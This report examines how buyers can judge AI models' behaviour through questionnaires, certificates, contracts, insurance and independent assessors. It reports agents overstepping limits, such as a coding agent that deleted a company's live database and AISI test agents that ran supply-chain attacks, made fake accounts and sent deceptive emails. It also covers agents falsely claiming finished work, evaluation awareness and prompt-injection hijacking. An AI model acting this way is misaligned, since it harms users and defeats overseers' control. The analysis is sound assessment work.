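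None of Purdue's 18 questions is directly about whether an agent exceeds its authority or behaves differently when tested. A vendor could volunteer either behaviour as a foreseeable risk, but a vendor that has never looked for them could leave them out and still answer honestly.

HECVAT covers some of the same risks through questions about limits on the AI. One question, AILM-01, is whether a language model starts with minimal permissions. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, part of a commercial guide, lists this question as critical, with a weight of 10 out of 10. Another, described in HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, is whether customers can switch the AI features off. SaltyCloud also lists restrictions on the tools a model can use and human approval of high-impact actions among HECVAT's topics.

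A buyer can benefit from these limits without knowing a model's dispositions, because they reduce the damage a badly behaved model can do. The buyer can also check many of the limits directly. For example, a technician can log in with the agent's account and try to open the payroll folder. Questions about these limits are probably the most useful part of a questionnaire for someone buying an agent.

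Permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work. An agent that reconciles the accounts, for example, has to be able to edit them. Restrictions can also fail, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the framework of 247 controls that AI-CAIQ accompanies. The framework's 13 controls for "model security" cover the model's integrity, the protection of its weights and the security of the service that runs it. These matter for model identity, since a buyer wants to know that nobody has tampered with the weights, but they don't measure how honest the untampered model is.

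Yes-or-no questions also suit a company's controls better than a model's tendencies. A sample question from the Cloud Security Alliance is whether the company reviews its audit policies annually, which a vendor can answer in one word. If a buyer asks whether a model ever invents facts, every honest vendor will have to say yes, but the buyer needs to know how often it does.

All three questionnaires rely on vendors' own statements, although vendors may have to support their answers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) also uses yes-or-no questions and has vendors state what evidence exists for each answer. That makes a careless "yes" less likely, but the vendor still chooses the evidence.

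### What certificates cover

Buyers who don't want to rely on the vendor's word often ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. The most common ones concern the organisation:

- A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a company's controls for matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, usually several months.
- ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A certified company has a system for identifying risks to its data and dealing with them.
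- ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. It covers matters such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

An auditor working to these standards might check that a developer assesses the risks of its models and keeps records of the results, but doesn't have to find out how often a model lies. In principle, a developer could have a good process for testing honesty, find that its model is fairly dishonest, decide that the risk is acceptable and keep its certificate.

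The label "third-party assurance" can therefore mislead a buyer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* has two levels for AI services. At Level 1, the vendor submits its own answers to AI-CAIQ. Level 2 adds outside assurance through SOC 2 or the two ISO standards, but that assurance still concerns the company's controls. A listing may not even cover AI specifically. OpenAI's entry in the Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) uses the general cloud questionnaire, although the products listed include ChatGPT Enterprise.

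Certificates are still worth having, because a company that keeps proper logs, handles complaints and controls its updates is more likely to notice and fix a misbehaving model. Advice in *National Law Review* describes certificates as a security baseline that is generally not enough alone. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu recommends pressing for independent audits where feasible instead of relying only on declarations.

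A certificate for a language model's behaviour would be harder to design than one for a product such as a kettle. Kettle certificates work well because the factory builds later kettles the same way as the one the laboratory tested. A language model's certificate would have to specify the version, instructions, tools and harness, and give failure rates for each kind of conduct tested, and a single update by the developer could make it out of date.

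### US rules on "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget office then told federal agencies how to apply it when they buy language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles from the order:

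- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

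Agencies must put these principles into new contracts for language models and, where feasible, into existing ones. They should also make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

The standard of proof is much lower than the principles might suggest. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

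- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Most developers already publish the first three. A card often includes some test scores, but a vendor could meet this minimum without reporting any tests of political neutrality. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* therefore makes the memo sound stricter than it is. An agency may request extra items, including bias test results and benchmark scores for honesty, if it thinks it needs them. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

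A model's behaviour is even harder to check when an agency buys through a reseller. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that the information available may then depend on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. An agency that buys a help-desk tool could get a promise of neutrality from a company that didn't train the model and can't explain its answers.

Individual agencies can require more. In May 2026, the Department of Energy published a contract clause that requires vendors to test for political and demographic bias on government-approved test sets and provide a summary on request. Vendors must also recheck compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect the model's accuracy, neutrality or safety. If a vendor doesn't correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause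 doesn't apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's sites, partly because the department hasn't resolved the complications that research raises.

The department also turned the principles into promises that a vendor can more easily keep. The executive order states that a model "shall be truthful", while the clause requires the vendor to warrant that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, and to document the model's known failures. Every current model makes factual errors, so no vendor could safely promise more. But the requirement now applies to the vendor's procedures, which certificates also cover, rather than to the model's conduct.

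Neutrality is easier to test than most dispositions. Both the budget office and the Energy Department mention prompt pairs, which are two requests that differ only in their political side. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of one party's tax plan, then for a speech in favour of the other's. A grader scores how helpful and favourable each reply is, and the average difference over n pairs is

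D = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two scores for pair i. A value near zero means no overall tilt. With 100 pairs scored from 1 to 5, and differences with a standard deviation of one point, D has a margin of error of about 0.2. Any agency with access to the model could run such a test itself.

A model that favours one party on taxes and the other on crime could still score zero, so the agency should look at each subject separately. A vendor that knows the test set could also train its model to pass. And the two principles can conflict. If the parties disagree about whether unemployment rose last year, and official figures show that it did, a truthful model will favour one party's claim. A simple comparison of the two replies would count that as bias. The clause prohibits only systematic favouritism, so one such case wouldn't violate it, but a badly chosen test set could penalise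 accuracy.

Supporters can argue that a large customer should use its buying power to get information that other customers can't. The budget office presents the rules as a way to increase public trust, and *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes them as transparency requirements. A federal agency that requests honesty scores gives developers a reason to measure honesty, and other buyers could benefit if they publish the results.

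The main objection is that the government has a stake in what counts as neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases and agendas it is meant to exclude. An agency under political pressure might treat an accurate answer on that subject as a violation, and a vendor that wants to keep its contract might limit the model's answers. The Energy Department's wording reduces this risk because it prohibits favouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Some risk remains because the government decides whether a vendor has complied.

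Despite these problems, the US rules are more explicit about dispositions than the EU AI Act's minimum list for model documentation. But the principles were written more for chatbots than for agents. The Energy Department's solicitations should state a system's "operational boundaries", yet its clause has no specific remedy for an agent that crosses them.

### Whether reputation can fill the gap

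A buyer might reasonably hope that a developer selling to thousands of companies will be careful, for fear of losing customers if its models behave badly. The survey gives this argument some support, since most of the large companies already used three or more model families and so had an alternative. Customers' opinions can also change quickly when they can see a difference in quality. Wang and colleagues at a16z recall an earlier survey in which software developers' ratings of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after the same people tried Cursor, a rival coding tool.

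Customers don't always act on those opinions. The same survey found many companies still using older OpenAI models because they "work well enough", and a16z reports that switching costs are rising. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions and tests to one model may put up with a moderate fault.

Hidden faults are a more serious problem, because a developer gains almost nothing in reputation by reducing faults that customers don't notice.

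An agent can even earn a better reputation by hiding its failures. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 85. The first reports all 15 failures. The second reports five and falsely claims to have completed the other ten. If customers discover two of the false claims, they will count seven failures for the second agent and 15 for the first. Most will prefer the second agent and recommend it to others, although both completed the same number of tasks.

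The trust that executives reported in the survey could be affected in the same way. Their greater willingness to buy directly from developers is consistent with two years of good service, but also with two years in which misconduct went undetected.

Reputation works better when someone else uncovers the fault. METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often and the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack both gave buyers information they couldn't easily have collected themselves. Both depended on someone who had access to detailed records and was willing to publish what they found.

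Customers could also learn more by pooling their records. Suppose a model falsifies a result in 1 task out of 10,000, and 100 companies each run 6,000 tasks. Together they should expect about 60 cases. If their reviewers notice a fifth of these, about 12 companies will each see one odd incident, which they may dismiss as a staff mistake. Someone who saw all 12 reports would have good reason to investigate the model.

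Existing systems only partly do this. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry is public, but its entries contain vendors' answers, not customers' experiences. Universities used to have a central collection of completed HECVAT questionnaires, but it closed in July 2025 and vendors now send their answers to each university separately. The US government comes closer. If an official notices a violation, the Energy Department can record it in the vendor's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies can consult before they award a contract.

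## How do contracts and insurance allocate the risk that remains?

Standard contracts mostly don't require the vendor to pay when a model fails, even if the buyer had no way to check its behavior beforehand. They make the buyer responsible for what the model writes and does, and they limit what the buyer can recover to about a year's fees.

### What the standard terms promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get the company's models and their outputs "as is", with no warranty that the outputs are accurate. Customers have to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They are also responsible for all activity under their accounts.

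In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI goes slightly further and warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with the documentation it gives customers or makes public. It doesn't guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents, has a version dated January 2026 with the same exclusion of indirect losses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions its agent features take on their behalf, and for setting limits on those features and reviewing what they do.

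Both companies accept one large risk, that someone will claim a model's output infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right. The developer will defend the customer and pay any award, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. There are exceptions. For example, OpenAI won't pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filtering or safety features. A developer can reasonably take on copyright claims because it knows what it trained the model on. It won't accept the same risk for an agent's actions, perhaps partly because it can't tell which customers have given an agent access to systems such as payroll.

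Consumers get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions the model takes for them and warn that these actions may not "operate as you intended". They cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over their use of the service. Some countries' laws override such terms. The terms also generally forbid consumers to use bots or scripts, so a subscriber can't run large automated tests of the app.

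### Contract terms that could cover a disposition

A large customer can try to negotiate different terms. In OpenAI's agreement, an order form takes priority over the standard text, and Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign. The table shows what a buyer could ask for and what the standard business terms already include.

| Contract term | How it could cover a disposition | What would prove a breach | Standard terms |
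|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty: a promise about the product | A maximum rate of scope violations | A rate measured over many tasks | OpenAI: conformity with documentation. Anthropic: nothing about behaviour |
| Service level: a measured target, with a refund if the vendor misses it | A refund for each action outside an approved list | The customer's logs | None |
| Indemnity: a promise to cover other people's claims | Claims by people whom an agent harmed | The claim, with proof that the model caused the harm | Intellectual property only |
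| Liability cap: the most a party must pay | A higher cap for unauthorised actions | The customer must first prove some other breach | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Audit right | Access to the vendor's behaviour tests and incident records | The vendor's refusal to supply them | OpenAI: a security audit report once a year. Anthropic: none in the main terms |
| Notice of model changes | A warning before the vendor changes weights, hidden instructions or default settings | Changed replies, though their cause may be unclear | OpenAI: notice if an update materially reduces functionality. Anthropic: none in the main terms |
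| Right to terminate | Exit after a confirmed violation | Logs of the violation | Anthropic: at any time. OpenAI: after an uncorrected material breach, or soon after notice of reduced functionality |

A warranty about the rate of violations would be hard to enforce. Suppose a vendor warrants that its agent will exceed its instructions in no more than 1 task in 10,000, and the customer finds one violation in 6,000 tasks. That would not prove a breach, because an agent that just meets the warranty would produce at least one violation in that many tasks 45% of the time. Three violations would be stronger evidence, since such an agent would produce three or more only about 2% of the time, but by then the customer may have been harmed three times. A fixed payment for each logged violation would be more useful, because the customer would have to prove only that the violation happened.

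OpenAI's existing warranty has a different weakness. A customer might argue that "documentation" includes the system card, although the agreement doesn't settle this. If it does, a card disclosing that the model sometimes exceeds its authority protects OpenAI, because that behavior matches the documentation. The notice clause depends on "functionality", which arguably increases when an update makes an agent finish more tasks by ignoring more limits.

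An audit right could be most useful for learning about a model's dispositions, because the vendor has records that no customer can produce. Vendors may be collecting more of these records. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models". The terms don't entitle customers to see the results of those reviews.

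### An agent that deletes customer records

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jacobs relates the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Crane was using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool. While working on a test system, the agent ran into a problem with login details and, unprompted, deleted a storage volume to fix it. This erased the live data and the recent backups, which Railway, the cloud host, kept on the same volume. The newest usable backup was three months old, so Crane and his customers began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some rental companies couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Crane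 contacted lawyers.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation is weak evidence, because the model generated it after the fact and it may not describe what caused the action. A log of the deletion request is better evidence of what happened, though a single incident doesn't show how often the model makes such deletions.

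Deciding whom to claim against was also complicated for Crane. If PocketOS reached the model through Cursor's account, its contracts were with Cursor and Railway, and it may have had none with Anthropic. Each company could also argue that another had contributed to the loss. For instance, Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the agent had found a login token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required.

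A company that buys directly from the developer has a simpler claim but would still recover little. Suppose it pays $60,000 a year in fees and tells an agent to remove duplicates from a test copy of its customer list. The agent deletes the live records instead, and the company loses $800,000.

| Loss | Amount | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the records | $150,000 | Probably excluded as lost data | Possibly recoverable as a direct loss |
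| Lost profits | $400,000 | Excluded | Excluded in most cases |
| Claims from the company's own customers | $250,000 | Outside the indemnity and probably excluded | Outside the indemnity and probably excluded |

To recover anything from the developer, the company first has to show that the developer broke a promise or was legally at fault. The developer will reply that the customer was responsible for the account, gave the agent access to live records and didn't require anyone to approve deletions. Even if the company wins, the cap limits the payment to $60,000, or 7.5% of the loss. If the agent was a "beta" feature, Anthropic's limit falls to $1,000 or less, and OpenAI accepts no liability.

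OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but this exception covers OpenAI's conduct, not the model's behaviour. To use it, a customer might have to show that OpenAI knew about a dangerous tendency in the model and ignored it, and the evidence would be in OpenAI's files. Both developers also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so even a customer who proved a fault might not be able to warn others.

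If the company's own customers sued OpenAI, the company could have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customer indemnifies it against third-party claims related to the customer's application or the model's outputs.

### What insurers will cover

Many companies would turn to their insurers next. US businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which covers injury to other people, damage to their property, and some other wrongs, such as defamation. These policies traditionally didn't mention AI, so they may have unintentionally covered some AI losses.

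In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
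- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but in July nobody knew how many had added them to policies. No leading court case had settled how broadly they apply. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It also excludes claims arising from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

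The ISO exclusions matter more to a company whose chatbot defames a competitor than to the one that lost its records. Standard general liability policies usually don't count electronic data as property, so they wouldn't have paid for the deletion anyway. A cyber policy might pay to restore the data, but the company should check whether it covers deletion by an agent with a valid login as well as by an intruder.

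Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many policyholders use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer should expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If instead one faulty update has a 1% chance each year of hitting all 1,000 companies at once, the average is still $10 million, but a bad year costs $1 billion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them underwriters might refuse the business altogether. He works for Verisk, ISO's parent company, which sells the wording.

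Fenwick, a law firm, compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers excluded cyber risk from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. Some insurers already sell specialist AI cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses caused by AI tools that perform far below expectations.

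To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often claims will occur and how large they will be. It can judge the size by asking what an agent can change, how much money it can move, who approves its actions and where the backups are. Like most purchasing questionnaires, these questions concern the company's controls. An insurer that covers performance also needs a baseline, which gives it a reason to test the model. If it agrees to pay when accuracy falls from 95% to below 85%, someone has to measure accuracy. This checks the model's behaviour, but mostly behaviour that is easy to see, so an agent that falsely reports finished work could still pass.

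Insurers could pool evidence of hidden faults from many customers' claims, but they will see only losses that someone noticed and that were large enough to claim for.

### Limiting the damage

Since a buyer may get neither proof nor compensation, the most useful precautions are often technical. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes from the PocketOS case that written instructions to a model don't work as enforceable controls. A buyer can use several measures that don't depend on the model's cooperation:

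- Narrow permissions stop an agent from doing some kinds of harm. An agent that works on a test system shouldn't be able to find a login for the live one. Backups should be somewhere the agent can't reach.
- Human approval helps with actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments. It works poorly if people have to approve everything. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will meet a harmful one about every 50 working days, and may have stopped reading by then.
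- Logs help staff to find and repair damage, and provide evidence for a claim. The agent must not be able to edit them.
- A staged rollout limits how much the company can lose at once. An agent might start with 1% of the customer records and get the rest only after a month without incidents.
- A second supplier lets a company switch off a misbehaving model and keep working. This helps only if the company has already tested the replacement.

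These measures reduce the harm a model's bad disposition can do, but they don't show whether the model has one. Logs are a partial exception, especially if they include blocked attempts. A company that sees its agent try 40 times to open a forbidden folder has learned something about the agent's disposition, and should think hard before giving it more permissions.

### Would more liability make vendors more careful?

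If vendors had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a financial reason to find and fix faults that customers can't see. Some experimental evidence supports this. In laboratory markets run by Dulleck and colleagues, making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem greatly improved efficiency. But those customers could always tell whether the seller had solved their problem, and the experimenters enforced the rule automatically.

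Real customers have to notice the harm and prove its cause. A vendor's expected payment is roughly

expected payment = n × p × q × L,

where n is the number of tasks, p is the rate of harmful faults, L is the loss from each one and q is the share of losses that victims both notice and prove. Suppose a model handles 100 million tasks a year and causes a $10,000 loss in 1 task out of 100,000. The total harm is $10 million, so a fix that costs $2 million is clearly worthwhile. If victims notice a fifth of the losses and can prove half of those, q is 0.1 and the vendor expects to pay only $1 million. It saves money by leaving the fault alone. In theory a court could correct this by awarding ten times the loss, but nobody knows q, and the caps in current contracts push payments in the opposite direction.

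Liability could also make vendors less open. If a published admission becomes evidence in a lawsuit, a vendor has a reason to publish less or to avoid looking for faults. Reducing liability for faults that a vendor discloses would help, but it might also encourage vendors to list every conceivable fault and leave customers to guess which ones matter.

Contracts also do little for people who never signed one, such as a traveller whose rental booking disappears. A cap agreed between a developer and its customer doesn't normally bind that traveller, who would have to prove that someone was legally at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity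 makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or the loss of data they don't use professionally, so the company whose agent deleted its customer list could not.

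## Can an independent assessor check on the buyer's behalf?

An independent assessor may see some of the evidence that a court could make a vendor disclose, and see it before anyone buys. A court can order disclosure only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Two government bodies do much of this assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and some kinds of misconduct. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST.

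### Access that customers don't have

Developers give these institutes some models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing without safeguards shows how the model behaves without the filters around it, whereas a customer whose dangerous request is refused can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

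Assessors can also learn how a product works inside. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and studied its design. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a hijacking attack, which uses injected instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. A customer trying the product would have been very unlikely to find these flaws, but benefits if OpenAI fixes them, even if no one publishes a report.

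Some assessors examine the developer's own controls. AISI, for example, has a team that attacks the internal monitors of leading AI companies to see what gets past them. Customers rely on those monitors but can't test them.

Assessors also have more time to build tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can attack such networks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. Many companies could afford twelve runs at that price, about $2,000 in total, but few could spend five months building the test.

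### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, a test went wrong in which AISI had asked agents to attack a simulated network and given them live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI points out that nobody told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access. AISI found that agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people.

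AISI based a new test on earlier incidents, this time with a simulated internet, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, which are meant to block hacking. The agent received a security task with a defined set of targets and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, a summary of earlier failed attempts. The testers then watched for supply-chain attacks (malicious code planted in software that other people install) on targets outside the task.

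Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs Astra sent a software project harmless contributions to win its reviewer's trust, then submitted the malicious code. It also used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

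These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI ranked the two models the other way round. Both results could be accurate, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach without learning to avoid another. On 9 September, less than three weeks before AISI published its results, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

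Skill may explain part of the gap between the models. A supply-chain attack is difficult, so a weaker model might try one and fail, and a count of completed attacks would not include the attempt. But AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

Customers are unlikely to see anything like 29.2% in daily use, because their version has its classifiers on, OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and most customers don't ask an agent to break into anything. AISI names simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, as the main limitation. In another experiment, an agent in a sealed AISI test system worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was.

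Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the automated reply was to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose software automatically answers an agent's questions should therefore make "no" the default answer for anything outside the task.

### American tests of Chinese models

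CAISI's best-known public evaluation, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three findings about conduct:

- Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.
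- With a common jailbreak, a form of words meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives.

The hijacking result soon became outdated as a guide to Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported a newer Chinese open-weight model's results on a private test called HijackEval. In the test, an agent works in a simulated office where testers hide malicious instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. For each model and situation, the testers use practice cases to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measure how often it works on new cases.

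None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that invents attacks and refines them against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who saw only the first result might have thought the model was immune. Z.ai, the vendor, hadn't published any hijacking results, so a buyer couldn't have got this evidence from it.

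CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 apply best to a company that runs the model's weights itself, with settings similar to CAISI's. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, at the reduced precision that Z.ai seems to use. It cautions that tests of Z.ai's endpoint or of other hosts might give different results, especially on security.

For the American models, the security tests used the same configuration that the public gets, so those results should apply fairly directly to customers of the same version. The capability tests in the same report ran American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so a buyer has to check the configuration for each test.

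Private tests also help check a vendor's claims about ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI measured it about 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, and 19 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. One possible reason for the wider gap is that no developer could have trained on PortBench's tasks.

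### Assessors with interests of their own

CAISI doesn't depend on vendors' fees, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to win. The commerce secretary used the DeepSeek evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening with an independent index that shows a fairly steady gap.

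Some evidence suggests that CAISI's evaluations are not crudely biased. For its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made the model look worst. It also published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests. A government's priorities can still influence what is tested, as with the benchmark of Chinese government narratives. A buyer can reasonably trust the measurements more than the press release.

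Private assessors may depend on the vendor for money or access. Irregular is a security company that Axios describes as OpenAI's third-party safety partner. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. This serious warning also advertises the model's ability, and it doesn't show a buyer whether the model stays within its authorised limits.

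An assessor that takes no money from a vendor can still depend on it. METR's agreement with Anthropic over Opus 5.5 let the company review and edit the summary before METR approved it. AISI and CAISI also get early access through voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked their findings could stop cooperating. It is therefore encouraging that AISI published a result that contradicted OpenAI's own. Before relying on an outside assessment, a buyer should find out who paid for it, who could change the text and whether the assessor was free to publish a bad result.

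Even an honest assessment may arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its finding about supply-chain attacks on 28 September. By 1 December, AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The December test measured how well the new model attacks a network when asked to, so it doesn't show whether the model still attacks unprompted. Customers who upgraded had no updated figure for the behaviour that had worried AISI.

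### Tests for consumers

Government institutes mostly study national security, but some of their work concerns ordinary conversation. In June 2026 AISI introduced RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask the question, and covers five languages in text and speech. *Ask Don't Tell*, an AISI paper, shows that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is.

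An assessor's results can depend heavily on the language used for testing. When CAISI asked the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was tested in Chinese and 7% when it was tested in English. A review that tested the model only in English would therefore understate the slant in the answers a Chinese-speaking customer gets.

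Consumer organisations can test the app itself. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, also assesses AI products. Without the vendor's cooperation, such an organisation can open ordinary accounts, hold the same long conversations on several apps, and have experts judge the replies. This is a good way to test for dispositions that show up in conversation, such as flattery, false confidence and unsafe advice to someone who appears to be a child. The results apply to the product people use, whereas AISI tested a version of Astra that nobody can buy. But testers with ordinary accounts have no internal records, can't switch off the safeguards and may not notice if the vendor later changes the model.

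### Audits and who will see them

Several arrangements made or proposed in 2026 would give outsiders more access, but most of them promise little to buyers.

The American government's main arrangement is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026 and which directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary, and a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* advises companies not to expect vendors to disclose the benchmark, and notes that the process provides no formal approval. A customer can still ask whether a vendor takes part and whether it has submitted a particular model. A "yes"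 would show some willingness to accept scrutiny, but it wouldn't show whether the model is honest, because the benchmark measures hacking ability.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI work in a similar way. They allow testing before release and in classified settings, and testers give feedback to a government task force. Secrecy is sensible when a report would explain how to attack a product, but it leaves buyers unable to tell whether a model on sale passed or failed. Federal buyers may be better informed, because CAISI has partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, on ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

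The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary as well. Its signatories promised to use outside auditors, which doesn't commit them to publishing the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests is an early example. This may be the most promising arrangement for a buyer, because an embedded evaluator could compare a claim such as "fewer than 0.01% of completions" with the records behind it. How much the buyer learns will depend on what the contract lets the evaluator publish.

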